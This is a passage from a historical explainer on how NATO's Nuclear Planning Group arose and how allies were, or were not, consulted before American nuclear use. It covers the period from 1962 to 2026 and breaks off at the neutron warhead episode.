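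Other countries had not taken part in these conversations, but they could have known about the stored weapons, because the White House had said publicly in November 1965 that it made warheads available to NATO allies while keeping custody of them. The American answers, including the one about war, went into the record of Congress on 9 July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature.

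## How did McNamara's committee become the Nuclear Planning Group?

The treaty left NATO's members free to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. By the time Rusk and Gromyko agreed on its first articles, in September 1966, five defence ministers had been holding such discussions for seven months. The talks grew out of McNamara's proposal to his NATO colleagues in Paris on 31 May 1965 that a "Select Committee" of four or five ministers study how the allies could take a larger part in planning for nuclear war, including the use of American strategic weapons. The committee would also look for ways to improve communications so that governments could consult each other in a crisis.

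NATO had already taken some steps in this direction. The Athens Guidelines of 1962 gave a rough idea of when the nuclear powers would consult their allies. After a meeting in Ottawa in 1963, the Supreme Commander opened his nuclear planning staff to officers from countries other than the United States and Britain and appointed a Belgian general as his nuclear deputy. Officers from other allied countries also joined his liaison team at the American bomber headquarters in Omaha. Hughes thought none of this had led to meaningful consultation or given West Germany the special role he saw as central to the problem.

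McNamara himself was more concerned with informing the allies. According to *A nuclear education*, American officials had gradually concluded that some of NATO's worst tensions arose because the allies knew so little about the American arsenal and its purpose. McNamara decided that teaching them would serve American interests best.

Washington had not told the other governments about the proposal in advance, but most of them liked it. The Italian government's *Draft Telegram to Italian Embassies and Permanent Representative to NATO* (1965), dated the same day, welcomed a restricted committee as a way to spread responsibilities then concentrated in Washington. Erhard told McNamara in June that he favoured the idea, although his officials worried that others would treat the committee as a substitute for a joint force. American officials insisted that it would supplement the talks on the fleet.

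In *NATO Tidying the War Room*, Time expected the members to be the United States, Britain, West Germany and, if de Gaulle could be persuaded, France. The magazine thought McNamara had designed the proposal to draw the French in. If so, he failed, because on 7 July France told the North Atlantic Council that it saw "no usefulness" in the committee. Hughes presumed the French regarded it as another American attempt to gain influence in Europe. They mocked it in public but did not try to stop the others from meeting.

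### Ten members and three working groups

In October 1965 Manlio Brosio, NATO's secretary general, told McNamara that a committee of four or five countries would need a larger base, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Circular Airgram From the Department of State* (1965). By then ten countries wanted to join, and NATO changed the name from "Select" to "Special" Committee. Only France, Iceland, Luxembourg, Norway and Portugal stayed out. Hughes thought that Italy and several smaller allies wanted a place in any body that dealt with the sensitive question of what role to give the Germans.

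Brosio and McNamara also discussed how to handle France. McNamara suggested that the defence ministers take turns as chairman, since the French might object to the secretary general. Brosio thought France might just possibly attend if the committee agreed not to discuss a joint force. McNamara replied that the members should set their own agenda, and Brosio agreed. In the end Brosio became chairman and France stayed away.

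Ten ministers and their advisers were too many for a frank discussion of nuclear secrets, so the governments planned three working groups. The United States and Britain belonged to all three. The Special Committee could only make recommendations to the North Atlantic Council.

| Working group | Other members | Chair | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, information and data | Belgium, Canada, Greece | Britain | What governments would need to know before they could consult about nuclear use |
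| II, communications | Canada, Denmark, Netherlands | Netherlands | Whether NATO's networks could carry such consultation in an emergency |
| III, nuclear planning | West Germany, Italy, Turkey | United States | Nuclear strategy, forces and plans |

The Americans had wanted only four countries in each group, and for nuclear planning these were to be the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy. The other governments had agreed to this before the ministers met in Paris on 27 November 1965. But the Dutch cabinet had instructed its defence minister, Piet de Jong, to insist on a seat for a smaller country, by which it meant the Netherlands. Canada, Turkey and Belgium did not accept that the Dutch could represent them. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* describes a long argument over lunch and telephone calls to The Hague,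 after which the ministers went to a private room and drew lots for the seat, which Turkey won.

Once the seats were settled, McNamara told the ministers the number, types and locations of American warheads in Europe, and which nations' forces would deliver them. He did not give the explosive power of these weapons, but he did give the total number and power of America's strategic weapons. The ministers could share the figures with those in their governments who needed to know them. The American mission reported that nobody in or around the meeting seemed to doubt that Washington meant to consult its allies more seriously.

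Healey concluded from McNamara's figures that NATO had "all the hardware we need for any conceivable purpose". He thought it lacked a political arrangement for deciding to use the weapons, and that without one the military procedures were irrelevant. Von Hassel disagreed about the hardware. He said that no country could depend entirely on the decisions of others for its security, and that the committee could not replace a collective force.

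The other ministers had less settled ideas. The Turks proposed letting NATO's commanders use tactical weapons in an emergency without waiting for political consultation, but the American mission did not expect the proposal to come up again. Giulio Andreotti of Italy suggested a new low-key alert that the Council could declare before the military alerts. Paul Hellyer of Canada asked whether a single country could veto the Supreme Commander's use of nuclear weapons, and nobody gave him a direct answer.

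Groups I and II were made up of specialists and began by sending out questionnaires. The British, supported by the Canadians, assumed that consultation would take place in the North Atlantic Council, and at first they opposed asking about direct links between governments. The Americans also had reservations, because an earlier decision barred them from telling NATO what their secure telephones could do. By September 1966 the first group had concluded that most of the necessary information existed somewhere in NATO but that the alliance handled it badly. The second had concluded that NATO needed more communications networks.

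### Washington and London, 1966

In the week of the planning group's first meeting, American officials discussed how far to go in consulting the allies. In *Memorandum From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, U. Alexis Johnson told the Defense Department that the committee would be worthwhile only if the United States discussed its nuclear planning thoroughly. Doing so would reveal secrets and force the government to decide how much say to give the allies. "There is obviously a point beyond which we are not prepared to go," he wrote, and he doubted that the President would relish 14 coloured telephones ringing in his office during a crisis.

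The minutes attached to his memorandum also record John McNaughton, one of McNamara's senior aides, saying that when McNamara spoke of involving the Europeans he really meant the Germans, and von Hassel in particular. McNamara would have preferred to talk only with the British and Germans, but the Italians objected strongly to three-way meetings. McNaughton also said that McNamara saw the committee as a possible alternative to a hardware solution. American officials were meanwhile telling the allies that the committee and a hardware solution were separate and that neither would prejudice the other. The German suspicion that the committee would displace the fleet was therefore reasonable.

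The planning group met in Washington on 17 and 18 February 1966 to discuss strategic weapons. The Americans put the allies' questions first on the agenda, and the non-nuclear members sought assurances about when NATO would use nuclear weapons. Then the Americans explained how they assessed the Soviet threat and how they planned, bought, deployed and targeted their strategic forces. McNamara said at the end of the first session that he had learned more about his colleagues' views in three hours than in the previous five years. The ministers agreed that NATO had enough nuclear weapons in general but that the non-nuclear members should take a greater part in planning.

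On 28 and 29 April they met in London to discuss tactical weapons. NATO's commanders for Europe and the Atlantic described the weapons they had available, and the British presented the lessons of their 1963 and 1965 war games in Germany. The ministers concluded that NATO seemed to have enough tactical weapons but that these had definite limitations, because fallout would land on allied territory and the fighting might escalate. They found it hard to predict whether NATO would gain by using nuclear weapons first in anything short of general war.

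Their agreement was striking because NATO relied on these weapons to make up for its smaller armies. But the agreement did not commit anyone to changing the plans. According to the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Special Committee. Meeting of the Nuclear Planning Working Group* (1966), the meeting was "open-ended" and reached no concrete decision. The London minute also mentions the possibility of replacing the Special Committee with a permanent body. Von Hassel had ended earlier meetings by reserving his government's position on a joint force, but he did not do so this time.

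### France leaves the integrated command

Between the Washington and London meetings, de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military organisation. In his *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson* (1966) of 7 March 1966, he wrote that France would remain in the treaty and fight beside any ally that suffered an unprovoked attack, but would leave the "integrated" commands and stop placing its forces at NATO's disposal. It would also recover full sovereignty over its territory, which he thought allied forces had impaired by their presence and their constant use of French airspace. He gave the Americans until 1 April 1967 to remove their troops and bases. Johnson asked for two years, and *Formally Rejected* (1966), in The Press, reported in April that de Gaulle had refused.

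Even before the letter, concern about France had affected the planning group's timetable. At the February discussion McNaughton said that if the group went on too long it might become an institution that the French could attack, but he also wanted it to last beyond NATO's ministerial meeting in June. After the letter, Washington wanted the group to approve a permanent body when it met in Paris on 26 July. The British and German ministers refused because they did not want to antagonise France and some smaller allies by creating an exclusive club in the middle of a crisis. They agreed only to let their deputies work out proposals for a meeting in Rome in September.

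The whole Special Committee also met that day, largely so that the ministers outside the planning group would feel included. Norway and Portugal had joined the committee by then, which left only France, Iceland and Luxembourg outside it. An American draft had put joint ownership on the permanent body's list of subjects, and in the planning group Healey proposed removing it. Some of his colleagues in London wanted to use the occasion to abandon the idea formally. Von Hassel accepted the deletion on condition that the record showed ministers had not ruled the subject out.

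France's departure delayed the permanent body by a few months but made it more valuable to West Germany. NATO had abolished the Standing Group, a small military steering committee of the United States, Britain and France. Hughes pointed out that the new planning group would be the only important inner circle left in NATO and would include West Germany permanently.

### The settlement of December 1966

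Under the deputies' plan, any interested country could join the Nuclear Defence Affairs Committee, while a Nuclear Planning Group of five or six defence ministers would hold the detailed discussions. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy would have permanent seats in the group, and other countries would rotate through the remaining one or two. Brosio wanted to chair both bodies so that nuclear planning would stay connected to the rest of NATO's planning, but all five members of the working group opposed this.

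The ministers met in Rome on 23 September and recommended a permanent arrangement to the Special Committee, though Hughes had warned the day before that some ministers might still prefer to wait. The communiqué appears in NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017), a collection of documents from the alliance's archives.

On 14 December the ministers approved both bodies in Paris. They met as the Defence Planning Committee, in which France took no part, so the French were not there to object. By then the planning group had grown to seven members, and the Special Committee had finished its work. The ministers also approved in principle the new communications network that the Special Committee had recommended.

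On 19 December the Nuclear Defence Affairs Committee chose the first members of the planning group, to serve from 1 January 1967 to 30 June 1968. Canada, the Netherlands and Turkey joined the four permanent members, and Greece was to take over Turkey's seat partway through. Canada and the Netherlands now had the places they had failed to get in November 1965. The additional seat was an easy way to satisfy them, but it made the group larger than the Americans had wanted.

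The Nuclear Planning Group met for the first time in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967. NATO's *First meeting of the NPG* lists the ministers who attended:

- Paul Hellyer, Canada
- Gerhard Schröder, West Germany
- Roberto Tremelloni, Italy
- Willem den Toom, Netherlands
- Ahmet Topaloglu, Turkey
- Denis Healey, Britain
- Robert McNamara, United States

Brosio chaired the meeting after all. McNamara led the discussion of strategic weapons and defences against ballistic missiles, and also reported on his government's talks with Moscow about slowing the arms race. Healey led the discussion of tactical weapons, and Topaloglu that of atomic demolition munitions, nuclear charges for blocking an invader's path. Schröder, now defence minister, led the discussion of the part that host countries should play in planning and using the weapons on their soil. The ministers again found that NATO had enough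 strategic and tactical weapons, and they ordered further studies of tactical weapons, demolition munitions and the role of host countries.

### From seven seats to the whole alliance

The group also soon became a useful source of information for Washington. In January 1969 the U.S. Department of State's *The State of European Thinking about the NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Issue* (1969) gave President Nixon an assessment that drew on three years of secret talks in the group and the Special Committee rather than on the allies' public statements.

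According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)* (2026), three of the group's seats rotated each year among the eligible countries. The larger committee met once a year to approve the group's proposals until 1973, when the group took over its work. The rotation ended in 1979, when NATO opened the group to all members because nuclear policy had become more important to all of them. Alberque writes in *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués* that the larger committee disappeared in 1979, but NATO maintains that it never formally abolished the committee. Iceland, which has no armed forces, began attending the group as an observer in 1987 and later became a full member.

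Today every NATO member except France belongs to the group, which usually meets at defence minister level, chaired by the secretary general. The North Atlantic Council leaves nuclear matters to it. Its work includes policy, planning, exercises, and the safety and security of the weapons. The Staff Group, made up of diplomats from the members' delegations at NATO headquarters, prepares its meetings and follows up its instructions. The High Level Group, made up of senior officials from the members' capitals and led by an American chairman, advises the group on policy, plans and the forces NATO needs.

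The group decides by consensus, so any member can hold up a change in NATO's nuclear policy. An American president, however, can decide to fire American weapons without the group's consensus. NATO's claim that the allies use the group to keep political control of all aspects of nuclear deterrence "at all times and under all circumstances" is therefore true of agreed policy but not of that decision.

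NATO says only that France "has chosen not to participate". In 1966 France also faced a formal obstacle, because the group was for countries in the integrated military structure, which France had just left. But France rejoined in 2009 and still stayed out of the group, so the rule cannot explain its absence now. The most likely reason is still de Gaulle's view that only a French government should decide how to use French weapons. Because France has its own arsenal, it also has less to gain from a voice in American planning, and if it joined, it might have to discuss its own plans with more than 30 other governments.

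## What were allies promised before a nuclear weapon was used?

The United States and Britain promised to consult their allies before using nuclear weapons, if there was time, but did not promise NATO as a whole that they would do what the allies asked. A few governments with American weapons on their soil got firmer promises, usually in secret. The Nuclear Planning Group dealt with policy in peacetime and would have had little to do in a war. A request to use nuclear weapons would have gone to the North Atlantic Council or, after France left the integrated command, to the Defence Planning Committee. Michaels traces the rules for handling such requests in *No Annihilation Without Representation*.

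### The Athens Guidelines of 1962

In the 1950s the allies had only a general expectation that Washington would consult them. Dulles told the Council in 1954 that the United States would do so, as long as the methods of consultation did not "themselves stand in the way of our security". In May 1961 the Kennedy administration asked the allies how NATO might control the nuclear weapons committed to it. Dirk Stikker, then secretary general, suggested weighted voting or a small group of members that would decide for the rest. According to Michaels, the Americans would accept neither.

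Stikker's report of April 1962 ended with a more modest set of guidelines, and NATO's ministers approved them in Athens that May. How firmly the nuclear powers promised to consult depended on the kind of attack:

- **An unmistakable Soviet nuclear attack.** The allies accepted that the chances to consult would be "extremely limited".
- **A large conventional attack.** NATO "anticipated" consultation.
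- **A smaller or more ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not hold.** The decision to use nuclear weapons would be "subject to prior consultation" in the Council.

The commitment is less clear for a limited nuclear attack. The National Security Archive's guide to the declassified records (2005) includes a smaller-scale nuclear attack among the cases in which NATO would consult, while Michaels does not list it separately.

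The firmest promise covered the least urgent kind of attack, but it still had some value because NATO increasingly thought a limited conflict, such as a seizure of West Berlin, was more likely than a full invasion.

The United States and Britain also said they would consult the Council before using nuclear weapons "anywhere in the world", but only "if time permits". The allies had wanted a worldwide promise since the Korean War, when they feared that an American nuclear strike in Asia might bring a Soviet attack on Europe. The condition weakened the promise a good deal, because in practice the government about to fire would judge whether there was time. A 1985 report to the U.S. Senate concluded that consultation was not mandatory and that the chain of command did not require it.

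The public heard little of this. The Athens communiqué (NATO, 1962) announced "special procedures" for exchanging information about nuclear weapons. It said ministers had reviewed what members would do in various circumstances, but it did not describe those circumstances or mention a promise to consult before firing.

The guidelines also left out the procedure. A Pentagon paper written two months later called the decision process "obscure" and said the Supreme Commander would receive his authority from "unspecified NATO authorities". General Maxwell Taylor, who soon became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy that the President's release of a weapon to a commander was separate from the decision to use it. Norstad thought the Council would decide once the President had released the weapons, though he later hinted that he would have spoken to the countries concerned one by one.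 When his successor, Lemnitzer, was asked during a 1966 exercise what he did with requests to use a few nuclear weapons, he said he put them on the secretary general's desk.

### Special weight, 1967–69

This vagueness was harder to accept under flexible response. In April 1967 West Germany asked that host countries have a "special influence" on decisions to use nuclear weapons. A year later the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected: the country on or from whose territory NATO would use the weapon, the country that supplied the warhead, and the country that supplied or manned the aircraft, missile or gun.

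This gave the United States special weight in decisions about every American warhead. It also gave the country a weapon was fired from the same standing as the allied country it landed on. If Belgium approved firing a missile from its territory at a target in West Germany and Bonn objected, the formula did not settle whose view came first, so the nuclear power would have had to choose.

The 1968 rule on special weight did not give allies a veto. It was no firmer than the answer Norway received after asking in 1960 that no allied atomic weapon hit a target on its territory without its government's approval. Norstad replied that commanders would obtain approval "to the maximum practicable extent".

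That summer Brosio sent the allies a questionnaire asking who could start consultation, who would make the final decision, and whether the allies should try to reach a common judgement on the time, place and number of weapons. Every government except the American one replied. In December the planning group's ambassadors agreed on the main points. A commander or a member government would send its request or proposal to the Council or the Defence Planning Committee, the governments would give their views, and the secretary general would pass these on to the nuclear power. The nuclear power would then decide, whether or not the allies agreed among themselves, and tell the others.

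British and Canadian representatives proposed letting the Council block the use of weapons after a President had released them. American officials objected that an enemy could then paralyse NATO by destroying a single channel of consultation. Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, told his colleagues that "consultation is Presidential business", according to the National Security Archive. He also doubted that a request would move up level by level in a real crisis, because everyone concerned would think of it at the same time.

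Brosio still wanted consultation procedures fixed in advance, so that the smallest members could see that they would be heard. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, answered in February 1969 that detailed procedures might lead the Soviet Union to doubt NATO's ability to act. But the State Department had warned Nixon in a January 1969 assessment that the allies might take continued reluctance as unwillingness to share vital decisions.

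American officials also took the position internally that they did not have to consult NATO even about a formal request from the Supreme Commander until Washington had tentatively decided to grant it. Allies that feared nuclear use would therefore have learned of the request when the President was already leaning towards approving it. Washington could also have refused a request without telling anyone, so allies that wanted the weapons used might have had no chance to argue for it.

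Practice seems to have moved some way from this by 1982, when General Bernard Rogers, then Supreme Commander, told the Senate that he would send a request to NATO headquarters, every member's defence minister and the two nuclear powers at the same time. The American view of consultation's purpose had changed less. Donald Rumsfeld, then ambassador to NATO, told the allies in 1974 that consultation did not aim at "the development of a collective view".

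### The political guidelines of 1969 and 1986

In October 1968 the Nuclear Planning Group asked Britain and West Germany to draft guidance for NATO's commanders on using tactical nuclear weapons first. The Europeans were in more of a hurry than the Americans, who wanted further study. NATO adopted the result in 1969 as the *Provisional Political Guidelines for the Initial Defensive Tactical Use of Nuclear Weapons by NATO*.

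These guidelines mainly covered why NATO would use nuclear weapons first. They treated that first use chiefly as a signal of resolve, meant to persuade the enemy to stop. The Athens Guidelines and the special-weight rule still determined whose views would be heard.

While the drafters were at work, the U.S. Department of State described to Nixon several conflicts they faced. Using nuclear weapons early would save territory and might avoid heavier use later, but governments needed considerable time to make so grave a decision. Firing only a few weapons was less likely to widen the war, but exposed NATO to retaliation from the enemy's whole arsenal. Striking targets on allied territory might look less provocative, but would do more damage there.

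Because the first weapon was meant as a signal, NATO had to consider what to tell the enemy, and ministers ordered a study of this in 1974. A warning sent before NATO had decided to use the weapon would amount to an ultimatum. A warning sent after the decision but before firing would let the enemy know that the strike was limited, but it might also prompt the enemy to strike first. NATO still had no formal procedure for such a message in 1983.

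In October 1986, at Gleneagles, Scotland, the planning group replaced the provisional text with the General Political Guidelines. Michaels ends his account in the mid-1980s because most later records are unavailable, so it is hard to say whether the 1986 guidelines changed whose views were heard, or what happened when an ally objected.

### Private promises to Britain and West Germany

Britain had the oldest arrangement with the United States. In December 1950, during the Korean War, Truman assured Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, that he would consult Britain before using the bomb unless the United States had been attacked, but he refused to put this in writing. In January 1952 the two governments agreed that any use of American bases in Britain would be a "joint decision", though only "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time".

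Officials turned this formula into a procedure in 1958. If there was long warning of an attack, the President and the prime minister would confer. If radar showed an attack already on its way, commanders could send bombers up to a specified line, which they would not cross without definite orders. This let commanders protect the aircraft at once while the two leaders decided whether to attack. The procedure worked for bombers because they could turn back, but it did not work for missiles, which could not.

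By 1961 the understanding was that the president and the prime minister would speak personally before certain forces based in Britain used American nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had also promised not to launch Polaris missiles from British waters without consent, but he rejected Macmillan's idea of extending this to 100 miles. New presidents and prime ministers routinely renewed the understanding, according to the National Security Archive. In 1965 Johnson and Wilson extended it to American nuclear depth charges stored in Britain for Dutch aircraft. The Americans did not tell the Dutch about the agreement because they feared other allies would ask for the same.

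In 1983, when American cruise missiles were about to arrive, British ministers considered asking for a dual key, which would have replaced the joint decision with joint physical control. They rejected the idea because it would imply that Britain had lost confidence in the Americans, and because Italy, which was also taking cruise missiles, would want a dual key too.

West Germany's arrangement was narrower. In late 1967 it asked for a right of consent over the limited ("selective") use of nuclear weapons based on its soil. In September 1968 Johnson and Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger exchanged letters that gave it a right to be consulted instead, and the two governments agreed to set up a hot line. The letters did not cover an all-out nuclear war.

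The Americans meant to keep London and Bonn ignorant of each other's arrangements. But in 1969 Helmut Schmidt, the new West German defence minister, told Healey about the German arrangement, to Washington's dismay. Bonn also wanted a promise from France, whose short-range missiles would probably have landed in West Germany. President Mitterrand gave one only in February 1986.

| Arrangement | Who should have a hearing | Whose view counted more | If that government objected |
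|---|---|---|---|
| Athens Guidelines, 1962 | All members, if time allowed | Nobody's | The nuclear power could still fire |
| Special weight, 1968 | All members, for selective use | The countries whose territory, warheads or delivery forces were involved | The nuclear power could still fire |
| Understanding with Britain, from 1952 | The British prime minister, for forces operating from Britain | Britain's, jointly with the United States | No joint decision, but the Americans kept a way out in an emergency |
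| Letters with West Germany, 1968 | The West German government, for selective use of weapons based there | West Germany's | The President could still fire |

Other host countries were promised less. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020) describes a Kennedy-era document that covers which governments Washington needed to consult, and its practice of deploying weapons in countries it thought it did not need to consult.

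An ally's objection could still have practical force, even without a dual-key arrangement. The 1985 report to the Senate noted that cruise missiles were supposed to leave their bases before firing, which required help from the host country's authorities. This gave the host "an effective potential veto". The host had no such veto over American crews firing from inside an American base.

### A request for release, hour by hour

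Suppose that in about 1980 the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, attacks West Germany. The commander of a West German corps wants to use ten small American nuclear weapons against the enemy's river crossings, all on West German soil. Michaels uses exercises, testimony and official papers to describe the main steps such a request would go through, but he does not say how long each took, so the times in this table are illustrative.

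| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The corps commander reports that he can hold for about a day and asks for the weapons. Higher headquarters check whether air strikes or reserves could do the job |
| 2 | The Supreme Commander warns governments that a request is likely. NATO calls this a "Whiskey" message |
| 5 | He sends the request itself, a "Romeo" message, to NATO headquarters, the defence ministries, Washington and London |
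| 7 | The request has reached every capital, and ministers meet to instruct their ambassadors |
| 8 | The President and the chancellor speak on the hot line, and the British prime minister talks to both |
| 10 | The Defence Planning Committee discusses the request, with advice from NATO's military representatives |
| 11 | The secretary general sends the allies' views to Washington and London |
| 12 | The President decides to release the weapons and tells the Supreme Commander and the allies |
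| 15 | The order has reached the firing units, which have prepared the weapons, and they fire |

An enemy advancing at 2 kilometres an hour would have moved 30 kilometres by then. The river crossings might no longer matter, and new targets would lie deeper inside West Germany. The corps commander would have to request the weapons before he needed them, for a battle he could only predict. He would also have to make the situation sound desperate enough for leaders to approve the request. A participant in a 1968 exercise noticed the effort it took to get staff officers to describe the situation that way.

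If the corps could hold for only ten hours, the President would have to cut at least five of the fifteen hours. He could not skip the request, his own decision or the order to fire. But the six hours between hour 5 and hour 11 are spent mostly on collecting the allies' views, and cutting those hours would reduce the total to nine. The words "if time permits" therefore mean that any shortage of time would come mostly out of consultation with the allies.

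If the President skipped the committee meeting, the allies would not be affected equally. He could still speak to the West German chancellor, because a call on the hot line takes minutes. Denmark and the Netherlands would depend on the meeting for consultation.

If the chancellor objected, the President's promise would require him to listen and give the objection special weight, but he could still go ahead with American units. If the plan relied on West German crews, the chancellor could probably stop them. A Dutch objection would carry no special weight unless the Netherlands supplied territory or delivery forces, even if Dutch troops were fighting beside the corps.

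### Answers to the shortage of time

The planning group tried to find out how quickly NATO could release atomic demolition munitions, which were useful only if troops set them off early. The U.S. Department of State reported that the time needed to decide to release a nuclear weapon was a major uncertainty that "cannot be quantified".

One answer was to settle as much as possible beforehand. The 1969 guidelines settled the purpose of first use, but ministers would still have to judge whether a particular corps needed ten weapons on a particular morning. Some allies wanted to go further and give commanders advance authority to use demolition munitions, but the Americans refused. They had been more willing in North America, where in 1965 Johnson and Pearson, the Canadian prime minister, gave the commander of the joint air defences authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency.

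NATO also rehearsed the procedure, but it became better at carrying out an order to use nuclear weapons than at deciding whether to give one. In the 1975 WINTEX exercise, the military commanders sent warning messages and requests, the Defence Planning Committee discussed them, and a mock British cabinet sent instructions to its ambassador. But the West German ambassador complained that other countries had not sent people senior enough. An American review of the 1977 exercise found that players tended to skip "the complicated procedures and weighty decisions" of going to war. No political leaders took part in Able Archer, the 1983 exercise in which NATO practised the move to nuclear weapons.

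In 1975 American officials worried about how long the requests took to reach NATO headquarters and the capitals. The early warning messages gave ministers a head start. Faster communications would shorten the two hours between hour 5 and hour 7 in the example, but not the time ministers spent debating.

A long discussion in 14 capitals could also have warned Moscow of what NATO was considering. In February 1983 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told its station chiefs to look for signs that NATO was preparing a nuclear attack, and its instructions described the consultation procedure quite accurately. American officials therefore had a reason to prefer loose arrangements, but Michaels thinks NATO's leaders made chaos in a war more likely by accepting them.

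### What NATO says now

NATO's description of its nuclear policy, updated in May 2026, calls the Nuclear Planning Group the forum for consultation and decision-making "in peacetime, crisis and conflict". The group had a narrower role in the Cold War, when the Council or the Defence Planning Committee would have handled a request to fire. NATO also says that the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of its weapons in Europe, and that an enemy would have to reckon separately with decisions by NATO, the United States, Britain and France. The public description gives no timetable and no rule for what happens if a host country objects.

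The principle of special weight seems to have survived. According to *NATO Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), countries that host US bombs always receive special weight in the group's discussions.

NATO announced that the Nuclear Planning Group's ministers had agreed on 18 June 2026 to strengthen the alliance's "nuclear planning capacity". A senior official said this meant having the planning and communications for allies to decide "at the speed of relevance", according to the UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow*. The ministers' statement was the group's first since 2007. For the 40 years before that, Alberque notes, the group had published a communiqué after every ministers' meeting.

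Kamp (2025), in *Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy for NATO*, had already argued that similar wording from NATO referred mainly to military planning and that agreed principles for nuclear strategy were long overdue. NATO says it updated its nuclear policy in 2024. If it still lacks agreed principles, as Kamp argued, better communications would bring ministers together sooner, but they would have to argue during the battle about what a nuclear strike was meant to achieve.

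## Did consultation change what the United States decided?

Consultation changed NATO's written nuclear doctrine and which American weapons went to Europe, but it had very little effect on what Washington did in a crisis or who could release a nuclear weapon. Measuring influence requires comparing what the allies asked for, what Washington had planned, and what happened. Cases in which both sides wanted the same thing don't show whether consultation had any influence.

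Some of the allies' influence is hard to document, because American officials dropped ideas that they expected the allies to dislike. In January 1969 the U.S. Department of State told President Nixon that the allies would agree NATO had more tactical nuclear weapons in Europe than it needed militarily. None of the Nuclear Planning Group's studies had shown how NATO could use more than a small fraction of them without destroying most of Europe. But the department expected serious political trouble if Washington suggested a reduction, because Europeans would fear further withdrawals.

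### The guidelines of 1969

The allies wanted NATO to threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war, because they thought this would best deter the Soviet Union. American officials worried more about how to limit a war if deterrence failed, so they wanted NATO to hold out longer with conventional forces. The State Department traced the disagreement to geography, since tactical weapons would do most of their damage in Europe, while a strategic exchange would mostly destroy targets in the United States and the Soviet Union.

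In October 1968 the Americans gave the planning group a paper on demonstration shots, such as a nuclear explosion in the air or over empty land. They warned that the enemy might retaliate even against these, and that the more obvious the demonstration, the less it would deter. The other ministers accepted this but still tended to believe that firing a few weapons was safer than firing many. They agreed that NATO should have the option but should aim at real targets.

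Britain and West Germany then drafted the guidelines. Other governments generally welcomed the draft, and the two countries revised it in response to the comments they received, according to Hansard's *North Atlantic Treaty Organisation*. Hansard's *NATO Forces and Nuclear Weapons* records that the defence ministers adopted it in December 1969, along with a second document on consultation procedure.

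The Europeans therefore got guidelines sooner than the Americans had wanted, and the guidelines were also closer to the European view. According to Kamp, most of the American military wanted to use nuclear weapons to change the course of the battle, while most Europeans wanted to use them to change the attacker's calculation of risk. The 1969 text treated first use mainly as a signal, and Kamp finds that its 1986 successor also mainly reflected the European preference. The allies made less progress on targets. The Americans wanted to avoid hitting Soviet territory for as long as possible, but the Europeans feared that the superpowers would then fight their war entirely in Europe. The Americans gradually gave some ground and agreed to discuss possible targets at a regular conference with every ally except France.

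*The Case for Nuclear Consultation with NATO* (Lutsch 2016) treats the 1969 guidelines as a model of real consultation. There are two reasons for caution. First, the State Department had already heard in January 1969 that the draft would not differ too much from American views, so the drafters may have been writing what they thought Washington would accept. Second, the guidelines did not bind a president, and because NATO never used a nuclear weapon, nobody knows whether a president would have followed them.

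### Demolition mines

Some allies argued that atomic demolition munitions were obviously defensive, because troops would set them off only on NATO territory, and so were less likely to widen a war. They wanted commanders to have authority in advance to use them. Censors have removed the names of the governments that pressed hardest.

Washington refused to let commanders place or set off the charges without a presidential decision, and the British generally supported this position. NATO's planners therefore had to prepare defences that did not depend on the charges.

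West German officials did change their views, losing much of their enthusiasm once they had examined how much damage the charges would do in Germany. This brought them closer to Washington's position, but they had good reasons of their own for changing their minds.

### What Bonn obtained for its own forces

West Germany won one firm right over nuclear use, in a private agreement with Washington. According to *The Persistent Legacy* (Lutsch, 2015), before 1968 the West German government had neither the right nor the means to hold back its aircraft and launchers if the Supreme Commander ordered them to deliver American warheads. The dual-key arrangement therefore gave Bonn less protection than its name suggests.

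In his letter of September 1968, Johnson agreed that the United States would not order a selective release of weapons for use by West German forces if the chancellor objected. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, Bonn had asked in 1967 for the power to confirm any selective use by its own forces, so it got roughly what it wanted on this point. For other weapons used from or on German soil, it had asked only for immediate notice of requests and for joint consultation, and American units could still fire them over its objection.

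### Two decisions in 1973

In June 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, promising to "immediately enter into urgent consultations with each other" if relations between them threatened to lead to a nuclear conflict. The Americans had discussed the text with the British but not with most of their other allies.

Georg Leber, the West German defence minister, reported that many officials in Bonn thought the agreement obliged the nuclear powers at least to consult each other before using nuclear weapons. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, Leber feared that this would undermine NATO's strategy. American officials replied that the agreement did not ban nuclear use, that the Athens promises still stood, and that it would not bind anyone once war had begun. The allies got reassurance about what the text meant but had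 no chance to change it.

Four months later, Egypt and Syria were at war with Israel. On the night of 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned Nixon that he might send troops to the region alone if the United States would not join him. Within hours a small group of officials led by Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, raised the alert level of American forces around the world, including those in Europe. Kissinger told the British ambassador that night, after the decision. Most allies learned of the alert later.

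The alert did not break the letter of the Athens Guidelines, which covered the use of nuclear weapons but not preparations for it. But it could have made American bases in allied countries more likely targets. Many European governments had tried to stay out of the war, and several had not let the Americans use bases on their territory to supply Israel. If Washington had asked them about the alert, some might well have objected.

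Kennedy had also not consulted the alliance before deciding how to respond to the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Michaels concludes that in many Cold War crises "consultation" meant telling the allies about a decision that Washington had already made. Shortage of time reasonably explains the lack of consultation on the alert, but not on the June agreement, which the superpowers had negotiated over many months.

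### The neutron warhead

The neutron warhead was a small nuclear weapon meant to kill tank crews with radiation while doing less blast damage nearby. The United States intended it mainly for use against a Soviet attack on West Germany. When the American press reported the plan in June 1977, many Western Europeans protested, including members of Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's Social Democratic Party.

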